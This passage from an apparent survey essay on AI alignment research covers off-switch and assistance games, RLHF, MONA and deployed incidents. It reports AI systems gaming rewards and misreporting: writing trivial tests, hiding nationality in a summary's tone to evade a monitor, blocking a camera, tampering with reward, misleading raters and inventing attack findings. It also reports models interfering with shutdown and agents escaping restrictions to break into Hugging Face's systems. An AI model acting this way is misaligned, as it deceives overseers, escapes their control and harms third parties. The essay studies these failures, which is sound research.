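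Giving the human more information can have a similar effect. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant does best to ask every time if the user can see only the first digit of her version number. If she sees the whole number, it does best to run one of the two types of code without asking. The average result rises from 1 to 1.33, but she has less control.

Garber and colleagues' results show a conflict between obedience and usefulness that doesn't depend on faulty goals or human error. In the file-deletion example, the user would lose 0.75 on average if the assistant had to ask every time. She might reasonably accept that loss if she suspected the assistant's goals were wrong, but the game assumes they are right.

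### The cost of asking

All the calculations so far ignore the effort it takes the human to consider a request. Suppose that effort reduces the payoff by 1 unit, and the holiday robot's owner never makes a mistake. At 60% confidence the robot still defers, because asking is worth 5 and booking at once is worth 2. At 95% it books without asking, because asking is worth 8.5 and booking at once is worth 9.

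In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved that if communication carries a penalty, a robot that is certain what the human wants never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. They advised people who value the off switch not to penalise a robot for asking.

Benavoli and colleagues' version of the game also specifies how the robot forms its beliefs. The human first sends it a set of preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The robot estimates her tastes from these and then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep the old one or ask her. They thought this more realistic than the analysis by Wängberg and colleagues, in which the robot doesn't learn the human's preferences and an irrational human deliberately chooses the worse option. Benavoli and colleagues confirmed that a robot will defer to an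 error-prone human only if it is uncertain enough about what she wants.

Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 preferences containing random errors. They compared three methods that keep track of uncertainty with one that produces only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would. The robot with the single estimate never deferred, while the others sometimes did. They concluded that developers should not build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty, because such systems might disable their own off switches. This conclusion is stronger than the simulation supports, because they count every decision not to ask as disabling the switch, even when the robot just keeps the old recipe.

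## Experiments with assistants that do not know the goal

A robot that keeps only a single best estimate of what someone wants has little reason to ask. Systems that learn from people often work in two stages, which makes a single estimate more likely. On TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, Rohin Shah described one in which a first module works out what the human wants and a second then does it. Shah, who did his doctorate at the Berkeley centre, was the first author of a 2020 paper on why assistance games are better than this two-stage design.

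In an assistance game, the robot learns and helps at the same time. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites Shah's work and describes the main advantage of this: the assistant can reduce its uncertainty about the things that matter for its decisions.

Suppose a robot is packing a suitcase for its owner, who is asleep. She will wake in 20 minutes and leave in 30, and the robot doesn't know whether she is going skiing or to the beach. The things she needs on either trip take 20 minutes to pack, and the things specific to one trip take 10. A robot that must learn the goal before acting waits until she wakes, and then has 10 minutes to do 30 minutes of packing. A robot that acts on its best guess finishes in time but may pack for the wrong trip. In an assistance game, the best policy is to pack the things needed on either trip first, ask where she is going when she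 wakes, and pack the rest before she leaves.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formalizes this situation. The assistant can learn nothing about the reward function until a certain time, when it learns it exactly. Until then, the assistant should generally avoid actions that would prevent it from achieving goals the person may turn out to have. The packing robot, for example, shouldn't send the ski jacket to the cleaners.

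A programmer could write rules that make an assistant ask questions at the right moment and keep options open. In an assistance game, the assistant does both as a result of maximising its owner's reward, provided that someone can solve the game. Until recently, researchers had solved only games with very few possible goals.

### A house that only the human can see

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley, including Russell and Dragan, built a much larger game for *AssistanceZero*. A human and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players make things out of blocks. The human can see a plan of the house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the human does. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. The pair earns a point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses a point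 for each mistake.

The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The larger number probably overstates the difficulty, because the goals in the experiments were all houses that people had designed for an earlier project. An assistant that has seen many houses can guess much of a new one from the outline of its foundation. It can also dig out the foundation without knowing much about the rest of the house.

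Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from the points it receives. The assistant easily learned to build a house from a plan it could see, but it was no help when the plan was hidden. If it is only 30% sure that a block is correct, placing the block loses 0.4 points on average (0.3 − 0.7). Nearly everything the assistant tries early in training therefore loses points, and it learns to do almost nothing.

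The best PPO assistant built about 7% of the house after several adjustments, including one that rewarded it only for its own actions. The researchers warned that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might prevent the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

### Predicting the plan and searching ahead

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which chooses moves in chess and Go by simulating many possible continuations. AlphaZero can do this because it is given the rules and the winning condition. The assistant in the building game isn't given the human's next action or the number of points an action will earn, so a neural network predicts both. The network also picks out promising actions and estimates how many points the pair will earn in the rest of the game.

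Each simulation starts from the current state of the game. The program picks a promising action for the assistant and draws a human action at random from the network's predictions. It estimates the points for both actions, moves to the resulting state and repeats the process until it reaches a state it has not yet examined. There it uses the network's estimate of future points and updates its estimates for all the actions that led there. After many simulations, the assistant favours the action the search tried most often.

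The points for a block depend only on what belongs in that position, so the network can estimate them from ten probabilities for each of the 1,100 positions, without a list of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. If it gives stone a 70% chance in some position, placing stone there is worth an estimated 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

The program trains by playing with a simulated human. After each batch of play, it adjusts the network's suggestions towards the actions the search favored, and the network's predictions towards what the human did and what the house looked like. The network also needs a memory to build up evidence about the house, and a version without one contributed nothing.

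The simulated human in the first tests completed 71% of the house alone, with 200 placements and removals. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 80% of the house, the human made 158 placements and removals, and the assistant built 27% of the house. AssistanceZero did equally well when the researchers turned off its search after training and let the network choose actions directly, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during the game.

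The training method depends on knowing the right answer for every practice house. This is easy in a game where the program assigns the plans, but nobody has a comparable record of what people really want from their careers or governments.

### Choosing a realistic human

An assistant trained with a simulated human can misread real people who behave differently. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans. Two pursued points as efficiently as they could, three imitated recordings of real players, and three combined imitation with searching ahead. The recordings came from only five people, who built houses in 18 sessions.

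After five minutes, real people had completed 42% of a house on average. The efficient models had completed at least 96%, the imitators between 13% and 18%, and the combined models between 40% and 44%. The imitators were probably slow because their small errors accumulated. Assistants trained with the combined models generally worked best with the other simulated humans, while those trained with the efficient models did worst. This result supports the view of Evans and others that a machine shouldn't treat people as perfect planners.

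An assistant with the wrong model of a human can do more harm than good. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a simulated person is still learning which of several options she likes, and a robot chooses for her after seeing what she would pick. When the robot had the right model of how she learned, it improved the results for all four kinds of imperfect learner tested. When it assumed that she already knew her preferences and made only random errors, she sometimes did worse than she would have without help.

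### Sixteen people and four ways to build

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that they trained in roughly the way companies train AI products. One predicted what a human builder would do next and did it when it was confident, much like autocomplete for programmers. The other started from the same network and learned to imitate an experienced player who had helped people build.

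They then recruited 16 people to build with the assistants. Each participant built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and in the other four they worked alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. The researchers didn't tell them which assistant was which. The ratings in the table come from these participants, and the other figures come from a simulated human of the combined kind.

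| Assistant | House completed | Human's placements and removals | Share built by the assistant | Helpfulness rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Imitation of a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | – | 4.0 |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated human about 27% of the work. The real participants also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with it than alone. With margins of error of 0.3 to 0.5, the average ratings are precise enough to show that people preferred AssistanceZero to the imitating assistant, but not to measure the difference closely.

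Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The assistant treated the broken block as evidence about the plan, without any programmed rule about walls.

The comparison is less informative about the methods behind commercial chatbots. The imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions of human help, which may partly explain its poor performance. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so the experiment doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF. They left it out because people would have had to judge single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

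### Deciding when to ask a question

Laidlaw and colleagues also suggested using assistance games to train language models, but left this for future work and didn't test it. Messages would be the actions, and written task descriptions would be the goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge from the description whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that fooled the user would still get a low score unless it also fooled the judge.

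*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the same theory to existing language models without further training. Its program, REVOIR, decides whether to ask the user a question or act at once. A language model proposes several interpretations of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each possible question, REVOIR simulates the user's answer, revises the scores and estimates how much the answer would improve its response. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble to the user.

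An invented example shows how this works. A user asks when a film came out, but two films have the same title. The assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she means the newer one. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0, and dealing with a question costs her 0.1. The options are worth:

Answering at once: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

Asking first: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

It should ask. But suppose she can correct a wrong answer, which also costs her 0.1, and then get the right one. The value of answering at once rises:

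0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96

The assistant should now answer rather than ask, because the user has to correct it only 40% of the time but would have to reply to a question every time. If the request were to delete one of two files, a mistake would be harder for her to undo, and asking would be better again.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on 2,000 ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. When the assistant had only one chance to answer, REVOIR gave more accurate answers than models that decided for themselves when to ask. Two other methods, which asked questions to reduce uncertainty in general, were about as accurate as REVOIR (one was slightly more accurate), but both asked more questions, between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many with GPT-5.4-mini. Some of these questions probably settled points that made no difference to the answer.

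When the user could correct the assistant afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions. It also needed less clarification overall, counting both questions and corrections, than every other method in this test, which used a small Llama model. Longer reasoning didn't produce the same judgement. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, apparently because it used the extra effort to compose an answer.

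The second test involved planning household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who has not mentioned that she avoids dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of the preferences of people it had no information about. An assistant that always asked did about as well, but it asked about eleven times as many questions. When the researchers also gave REVOIR examples of other people's preferences, the figure rose to 56%, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions.

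The result without examples is the better test of the decision rule. It suggests that REVOIR mainly helps by avoiding unnecessary questions, and that the examples account for much of its lead over the assistant that always asked. Even at its best, REVOIR failed to satisfy more than two-fifths of the preferences. It also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss the value of two questions that are useful only together.

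Both tests used simulated users. In the question-answering test, human annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases (81%) about whether to accept an answer. That is reasonable support for the simulation, but real users may ignore questions or give answers that are as ambiguous as the request.

### When the goal is outside the model

The assistants in these experiments started with good assumptions about what kind of thing people might want. AssistanceZero trained on houses and helped people build other houses from the same collection. None of those people wanted a bridge, or wanted it to leave the site alone. The theory predicts the most serious trouble in such cases, because a machine whose assumptions exclude the true goal can misinterpret every correction. The experiments are good evidence that researchers can approximately solve large assistance games and that the resulting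 assistants can help people. They are much weaker evidence that a machine with the wrong assumptions would accept correction, especially if it were more capable than its users and could do more damage than these assistants could.

One alternative is to help people without inferring their goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even a slightly wrong reward function can lead to catastrophic results, and instead trains assistants to increase a person's influence over what happens next. An assistant of this kind might open doors and fetch tools without guessing what the person is building. However, people don't always want more influence; someone trying to quit smoking, for example, may prefer to keep cigarettes out of reach.

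Researchers have also tested whether current language models comply when someone tries to shut them down, and some models interfered with the shutdown in some tests. These results matter for safety, but they don't directly test the off-switch theorem, because developers did not build these models to explicitly represent uncertainty about how much an action is worth to a person.

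## Experiments with training on human approval

Laidlaw and colleagues left RLHF out of their building game because people find it hard to judge a single action, such as a step to the left. Arthur, Christiano's approval-directed agent, also needs ratings of single actions, and a machine that learns by trial and error takes far more actions than anyone could rate. In 2017 Christiano, by then at OpenAI, and others addressed both difficulties by showing people short video clips and training a second model to predict which ones people would prefer.

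### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the score. As the agent acts, a person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learns from her answers to assign a number to each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the agent to maximize the total.

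If the numbers add up to R₁ over the first clip and R₂ over the second, the reward model predicts that she will prefer the first with probability:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Similarly, the difference between two players' chess ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training minimizes a loss of −log P if she prefers the first clip and −log(1 − P) if she prefers the second. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two. If the totals are 2 and 1, P is 0.73, so the loss is 0.31 if she picks the first clip and 1.31 if she picks the second. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%, which limits how much one careless answer can distort the model.

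| Task | Comparisons made by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most, but the agent never cleared the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
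| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Level with moving cars for much of the time |

People took three to five seconds on average to make each comparison, and they judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Teaching the backflip took under an hour of human time, although nobody knew how to write a reward function for it. The evidence from real people is weaker than it looks in the table, because the researchers ran each of the standard tasks only once with human feedback and supplied the feedback for the last three behaviours themselves.

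These results weaken one of the objections in *Approval directed agents*. In the section he later withdrew, Christiano had written in 2014 that the scarcity of data on approval would be "a huge problem" for black-box search. A few hundred comparisons were enough for simple behaviour, because the reward model could replace the person's feedback the rest of the time.

Another of his objections held up better. He had warned that an agent selected for high approval in test cases might not behave well in general. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent later reached situations the reward model had not been trained to evaluate. In the table-tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same rally forever. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped prevent this, but it requires a person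 to keep evaluating the agent's behavior.

### From clips to chatbots

The method suited language because people can recognise a good summary more easily than they can define one. In 2020 Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano and Amodei, used it to train a model to summarise text. OpenAI later used it to train models to follow instructions, and then to train ChatGPT. Other companies adopted similar methods, and RLHF became a standard stage in training language models.

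The 2017 paper doesn't cite Christiano's post on approval-directed agents, so the link between them is that Christiano wrote the post and co-wrote the paper. The paper does cite cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and notes that its method could be seen as a CIRL game in which the human can only state preferences. This comparison explains how the method fits the CIRL framework, but doesn't show where the researchers got the idea.

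RLHF also differs from approval-direction in what the agent maximises. Arthur compares the ratings of single actions, whereas the 2017 agents maximised the sum of predicted rewards over a whole episode, so they could gain by taking a low-reward action that led to higher rewards later.

Suppose a robot has two minutes to tidy a room while a person watches through a camera and rates each minute. She would rate each minute of tidying 0.6, for a total of 1.2. If the robot instead spent the first minute turning the camera towards the only tidy corner, she would rate that minute 0.3 and the second 1.0, because the room would look perfect, for a total of 1.3. A robot that maximises the total turns the camera, while an approval-directed robot compares 0.6 with 0.3 and starts tidying.

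The difference is much smaller for a chatbot whose developers treat each reply as one action and give it one rating. RLHF is then close to approval-direction, though with a less careful overseer. Hugh was supposed to consider each action for hours, while the contractors in 2017 took a few seconds. The difference matters again when developers train a model on tasks with many steps and reward it for the final result.

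### Amplification on artificial problems

Longer tasks are also harder to judge, so Christiano wanted to strengthen the overseer through iterated amplification. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the idea on algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. The system received no external reward and had to learn from combinations of solutions to easier problems, much as someone who knows the way from home to the station and from the station to the museum can work out the way from home to the museum. The researchers found that it could learn complex behaviour efficiently.

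This supports Christiano's claim that a weak overseer can train a stronger system, at least where a problem divides neatly into parts with definite answers. The experiments did not test whether people could divide up a question such as whether a contract is fair. They also give little evidence about whether errors accumulate when an overseer's judgement is unreliable.

### Optimising one step at a time

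In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind returned to rating single actions. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through several actions that work only in combination, like turning the camera and then sitting still. Rohin Shah, who had argued for assistance games at Berkeley, was the senior author.

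Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest reward now plus all the reward expected later. MONA ignores later rewards and favours the action with the highest value of:

rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful. If an action sets up a trick that the overseer doesn't detect, the trick's later success doesn't increase the reward for that action.

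Farquhar and colleagues cite one of the period's smaller statements, Christiano's work on approval-directed agents, ten years later. They describe it as having "a similar conceptual target", which they formalise and test, but they don't say that they took their method from it.

They also proved that, when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to control the approval it gets immediately, so it still has a reason to manipulate Hugh, for example by making him believe that a bad action will turn out well.

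### Trivial tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial environments, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another language model scores the tests for correctness, but has no instruction to check whether they cover the whole problem. The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the code. Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and the model's code passes 70% of them, while trivial tests score 0.8 and its code passes them all:

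Thorough tests: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.7 = 0.79

Trivial tests: 0.1 × 0.8 + 1 = 1.08

Ordinary training therefore favours trivial tests. MONA compares only 0.09 with 0.08 in the first step and favours thorough ones.

The models behaved much as this calculation suggests. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, a model asked to write a program that sorts a list wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote one that sorted the list. MONA models got lower scores during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests, and this held across ten runs of each method. However, the researchers had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems to have much to learn. They believed this affected the training in subtle ways.

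In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application and then uses only that summary to decide whether to approve it. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers invented the data so that the "right" decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched her finances (whether her income exceeded her expenses) only 70% of the time. A right decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so a model that uses only her finances can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

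MONA models reached roughly that limit, while models under ordinary training exceeded it without alerting the monitor. The ordinarily trained models had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to read the tone when making the decision. When the researchers switched the nationalities and kept everything else the same, these models did much worse, but the MONA models did not.

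In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The monitor therefore doesn't seem to have caused the concealment, but it didn't detect it either.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent should push in only one. If it first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both. The game lasts at most 50 steps, so the extra moves lose the agent less than 0.5 points, and pushing in the second box always raises its score. The agent learned to block the camera under ordinary training but pushed in only one box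 under MONA. MONA also corrected an agent that started out blocking the camera every time, so its success didn't depend on the agent never discovering that strategy.

### The overseer's foresight and its limits

A one-step agent depends heavily on the overseer. Without any approval signal, the one-step agent in Camera Dropbox did not learn to complete the task. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to plan more steps ahead to do well, but if it planned too far ahead, it blocked the camera again. Even with large errors, an agent within a certain range of planning horizons usually did the job without cheating. A developer facing an unknown form of cheating would have to guess where that range lies.

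The programming result also depends on the rater. In an interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers, Filan pointed out that trivial tests can be perfectly correct. If they score as well as thorough ones, MONA does not train the model to prefer either. Lindner replied that the rater probably scored thorough tests slightly higher despite its instructions, much as a person would find ten identical tests odd. He added that both methods used the same rater and only ordinary training led to this kind of cheating. That comparison shows that ignoring later rewards made a difference, but the team had not tested a rater that judged correctness alone.

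An older objection, from the researcher Richard Ngo, is that the overseer may misjudge what an action will lead to. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves because she imagines a bestseller, not realising that the finished book would be propaganda for AI. Her approval rewards the first step of a bad long-term plan, even though the AI optimises only that step. This is a version of the 2014 concern that Hugh may give high ratings to actions he misunderstands.

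Christiano had included the benefit of hindsight among the resources that Hugh could use, but Farquhar and colleagues found that letting the overseer see what actually happens can be dangerous. In the loan environment, they replaced the first-step rating with the result obtained by a separate, unchanging model that made the decision from the summary. The agent soon learned to influence that model through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Because the rating was an automatic score, a person who examined the outcome might have noticed something wrong, but she would have had to spot a difference in tone that the monitor missed.

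An agent trained on approval based only on foresight can miss good actions that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the move's value would not have approved it, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. Christiano described this limit in 2014, when he wrote that the weaker of Arthur and Hugh determines the quality of the decisions. A mathematical result makes the limit somewhat less severe. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, and it can do better by choosing the best action at each step.

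The team did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could usually detect and correct cheating by those systems. The method also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming environment, some models wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs.

MONA also does not settle whether an approval-directed agent would develop goals of its own, which Christiano thought was probably the most important question. It stops training from rewarding long-term cheating, but a model that already has long-term aims for some other reason might still pursue them.

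### A small test of learned approval

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from an exact calculation of how well a well-behaved agent would do, which no real overseer could supply. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this calculation with two simple models that learn from examples. One estimates the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it belongs to cheating. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

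| Training | Blocks the camera and cheats | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original team released. Heath reran a simpler version of the experiment but did not repeat the neural-network training behind these figures, so the figures are not an independent replication. The language-model experiments would be harder to repeat exactly because Google DeepMind did not publish some details of its training procedure.

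The last row is Heath's own result. The agent never cheated, but it seldom did the intended task. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the poor performance could be due to weak approval, short training or both. Heath also ran most of the variants only once.

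The result is consistent with Christiano's prediction that an agent that misunderstands its overseer will tend to be inert rather than malicious. A much longer run would be a better test, because the agent might then learn either to do the job or to exploit mistakes in the learned approval.

### Raters who were pleased or misled

Experiments with language models give less support to Christiano's prediction that a careless Hugh would get a lazy Arthur and soon notice. A careless rater can also reward a model for sounding right, and such a model doesn't look lazy.

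The simplest case is sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. If a user is convinced that her business plan will succeed, she may rate an encouraging answer more highly than an accurate one. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues studied this behaviour in models trained on human feedback, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because of it. Farquhar and colleagues give it as an example of a problem that MONA can't solve, because the model needs only one flattering reply to get a high rating.

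Two experiments in 2024 found behaviour that went beyond flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan, trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate the most susceptible users. Denison and colleagues gave models a series of tasks with increasingly serious ways to cheat, and some models that had learned to flatter went on to tamper with their own reward. These experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur under normal training, because the researchers had designed the rewards to be easy to exploit.

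*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, including Steinhardt, addressed this weakness. The researchers used standard RLHF and did not set out to produce a misleading model. They measured how accurately people judged the model's answers before and after RLHF, to see whether people became easier to mislead.

The models learned to convince people that wrong answers were right. In a programming task, they produced partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators had written. The programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for.

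This strongly supports the objection that Hugh may overrate actions he misunderstands. It also shows that a model can become misleading without any plan to deceive, because training rewards the mistakes that evaluators overlook. Wen and colleagues warned that methods for detecting deliberately misleading models may not work on models that became misleading this way.

In 2025, Liang and colleagues, including Griffiths and Fernández Fisac, suggested reducing sycophancy by showing raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they judge it. A user who sees her business fail in the simulation, for example, has less reason to reward an answer that encouraged her. But the simulation gives raters a form of hindsight, which Farquhar and colleagues found could bring back cheating over several steps. They preferred to keep the overseer's judgement independent of outcomes and help her recognise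 misleading answers by other methods, such as scalable oversight.

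## What deployed systems show about the risks named in 2015

Several of the researchers who studied flattering and misleading models designed their experiments to make the fault likely to appear. Incidents outside such experiments are messier, but they show what happened when nobody was trying to produce the fault. By 2026, enough of these incidents had occurred to compare with the five dangers in Steinhardt's essay: cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons, mis-optimisation, unemployment and opaque systems.

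In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt expected some of these risks to materialise "even in the medium term", but he gave no dates or probabilities. He also thought each danger unlikely, so the absence of a worldwide catastrophe since then doesn't refute him. Smaller incidents can support his view if they happened the way he described.

Companies can disclose only the incidents they detect, and they often choose which to publish, so the known cases don't show how common a problem is. A correct forecast also doesn't show whether the text containing it had any influence. Dietterich and Horvitz warned of cyber-attacks in the same year as Steinhardt, and attackers could have acted as they did without reading either warning.

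### Espionage with an AI system

Steinhardt feared that a small group would use AI to hijack cars and other connected devices as weapons, and that nobody would detect the plan in advance. The best-documented attack carried out largely by AI was instead aimed at spying.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's AI system, Claude, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours,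 while its operator worked for two to ten minutes.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The case matches Steinhardt's mechanism in one important respect, because AI did work that would otherwise have needed a team of skilled people. But the attackers were a well-resourced, government-backed group, and they stole information rather than turning devices into weapons. Anthropic thought that less experienced groups could now potentially do the same, but it had not observed this.

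Steinhardt's argument that nobody could control the spread of AI has so far been only partly right. The attackers depended on a system that Anthropic runs on its own computers, so the company could ban their accounts. This protection disappears once anyone can download a comparable model, which OpenAI expects to happen soon.

Tests give a better idea of how quickly the danger is growing than single incidents do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The length would grow about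 2.8 times in a year at the earlier rate and about 5.9 times at the revised one.

Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. They completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could no longer measure their limit. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. In a separate test, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts.

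That network was small and undefended, and the test began with the attacker already inside, so AISI doesn't claim to know how well the models would do against real organisations that are defending themselves. OpenAI makes a stronger claim about its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

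### Drones and the question of who chose the target

The evidence on autonomous weapons is much weaker. Steinhardt worried that governments and terrorists could use small, cheap drones as weapons. Such drones have since become ordinary weapons of war, most visibly in Ukraine, where both sides have used them in very large numbers. But people have steered most of them, so they support his worry about cheap drones more than his worry about autonomy.

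The most cited case is from Libya. A United Nations panel reported that in March 2020 drones and other weapons hunted down retreating fighters, and that some of these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that these weapons were operating without a link at the time, or that they killed anyone.

This uncertainty is hard to resolve because the same drone may have one mode in which a person selects the target and another in which software does. The wreckage may not show which mode was in use, and armies have little reason to disclose it. It is therefore impossible to tell from the public record how far this fear has come true.

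### Agents that wanted a passing score

Mis-optimisation, in which a capable system gains power while pursuing too narrow a goal, was the most speculative danger on Steinhardt's list. A real but limited example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran many copies, or agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got round these restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

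Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky strategies.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They had found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could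 not have improved their scores.

This is a fairly clear case of mis-optimisation. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They gained access to other people's computers because it seemed useful for passing a test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own account of the incident, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

Steinhardt's explanation was that contact with the world corrects a machine's false beliefs but seldom its wrong values. The incident supports the narrower version of this argument, that a machine can know what people want without pursuing it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined it anyway. One noted that it was "arguably unauthorized" and continued.

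In another respect the cause was worse than the missing feedback he described, because the agents did receive feedback and it rewarded cheating. OpenAI found that agents had cheated in increasingly complicated ways during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour.

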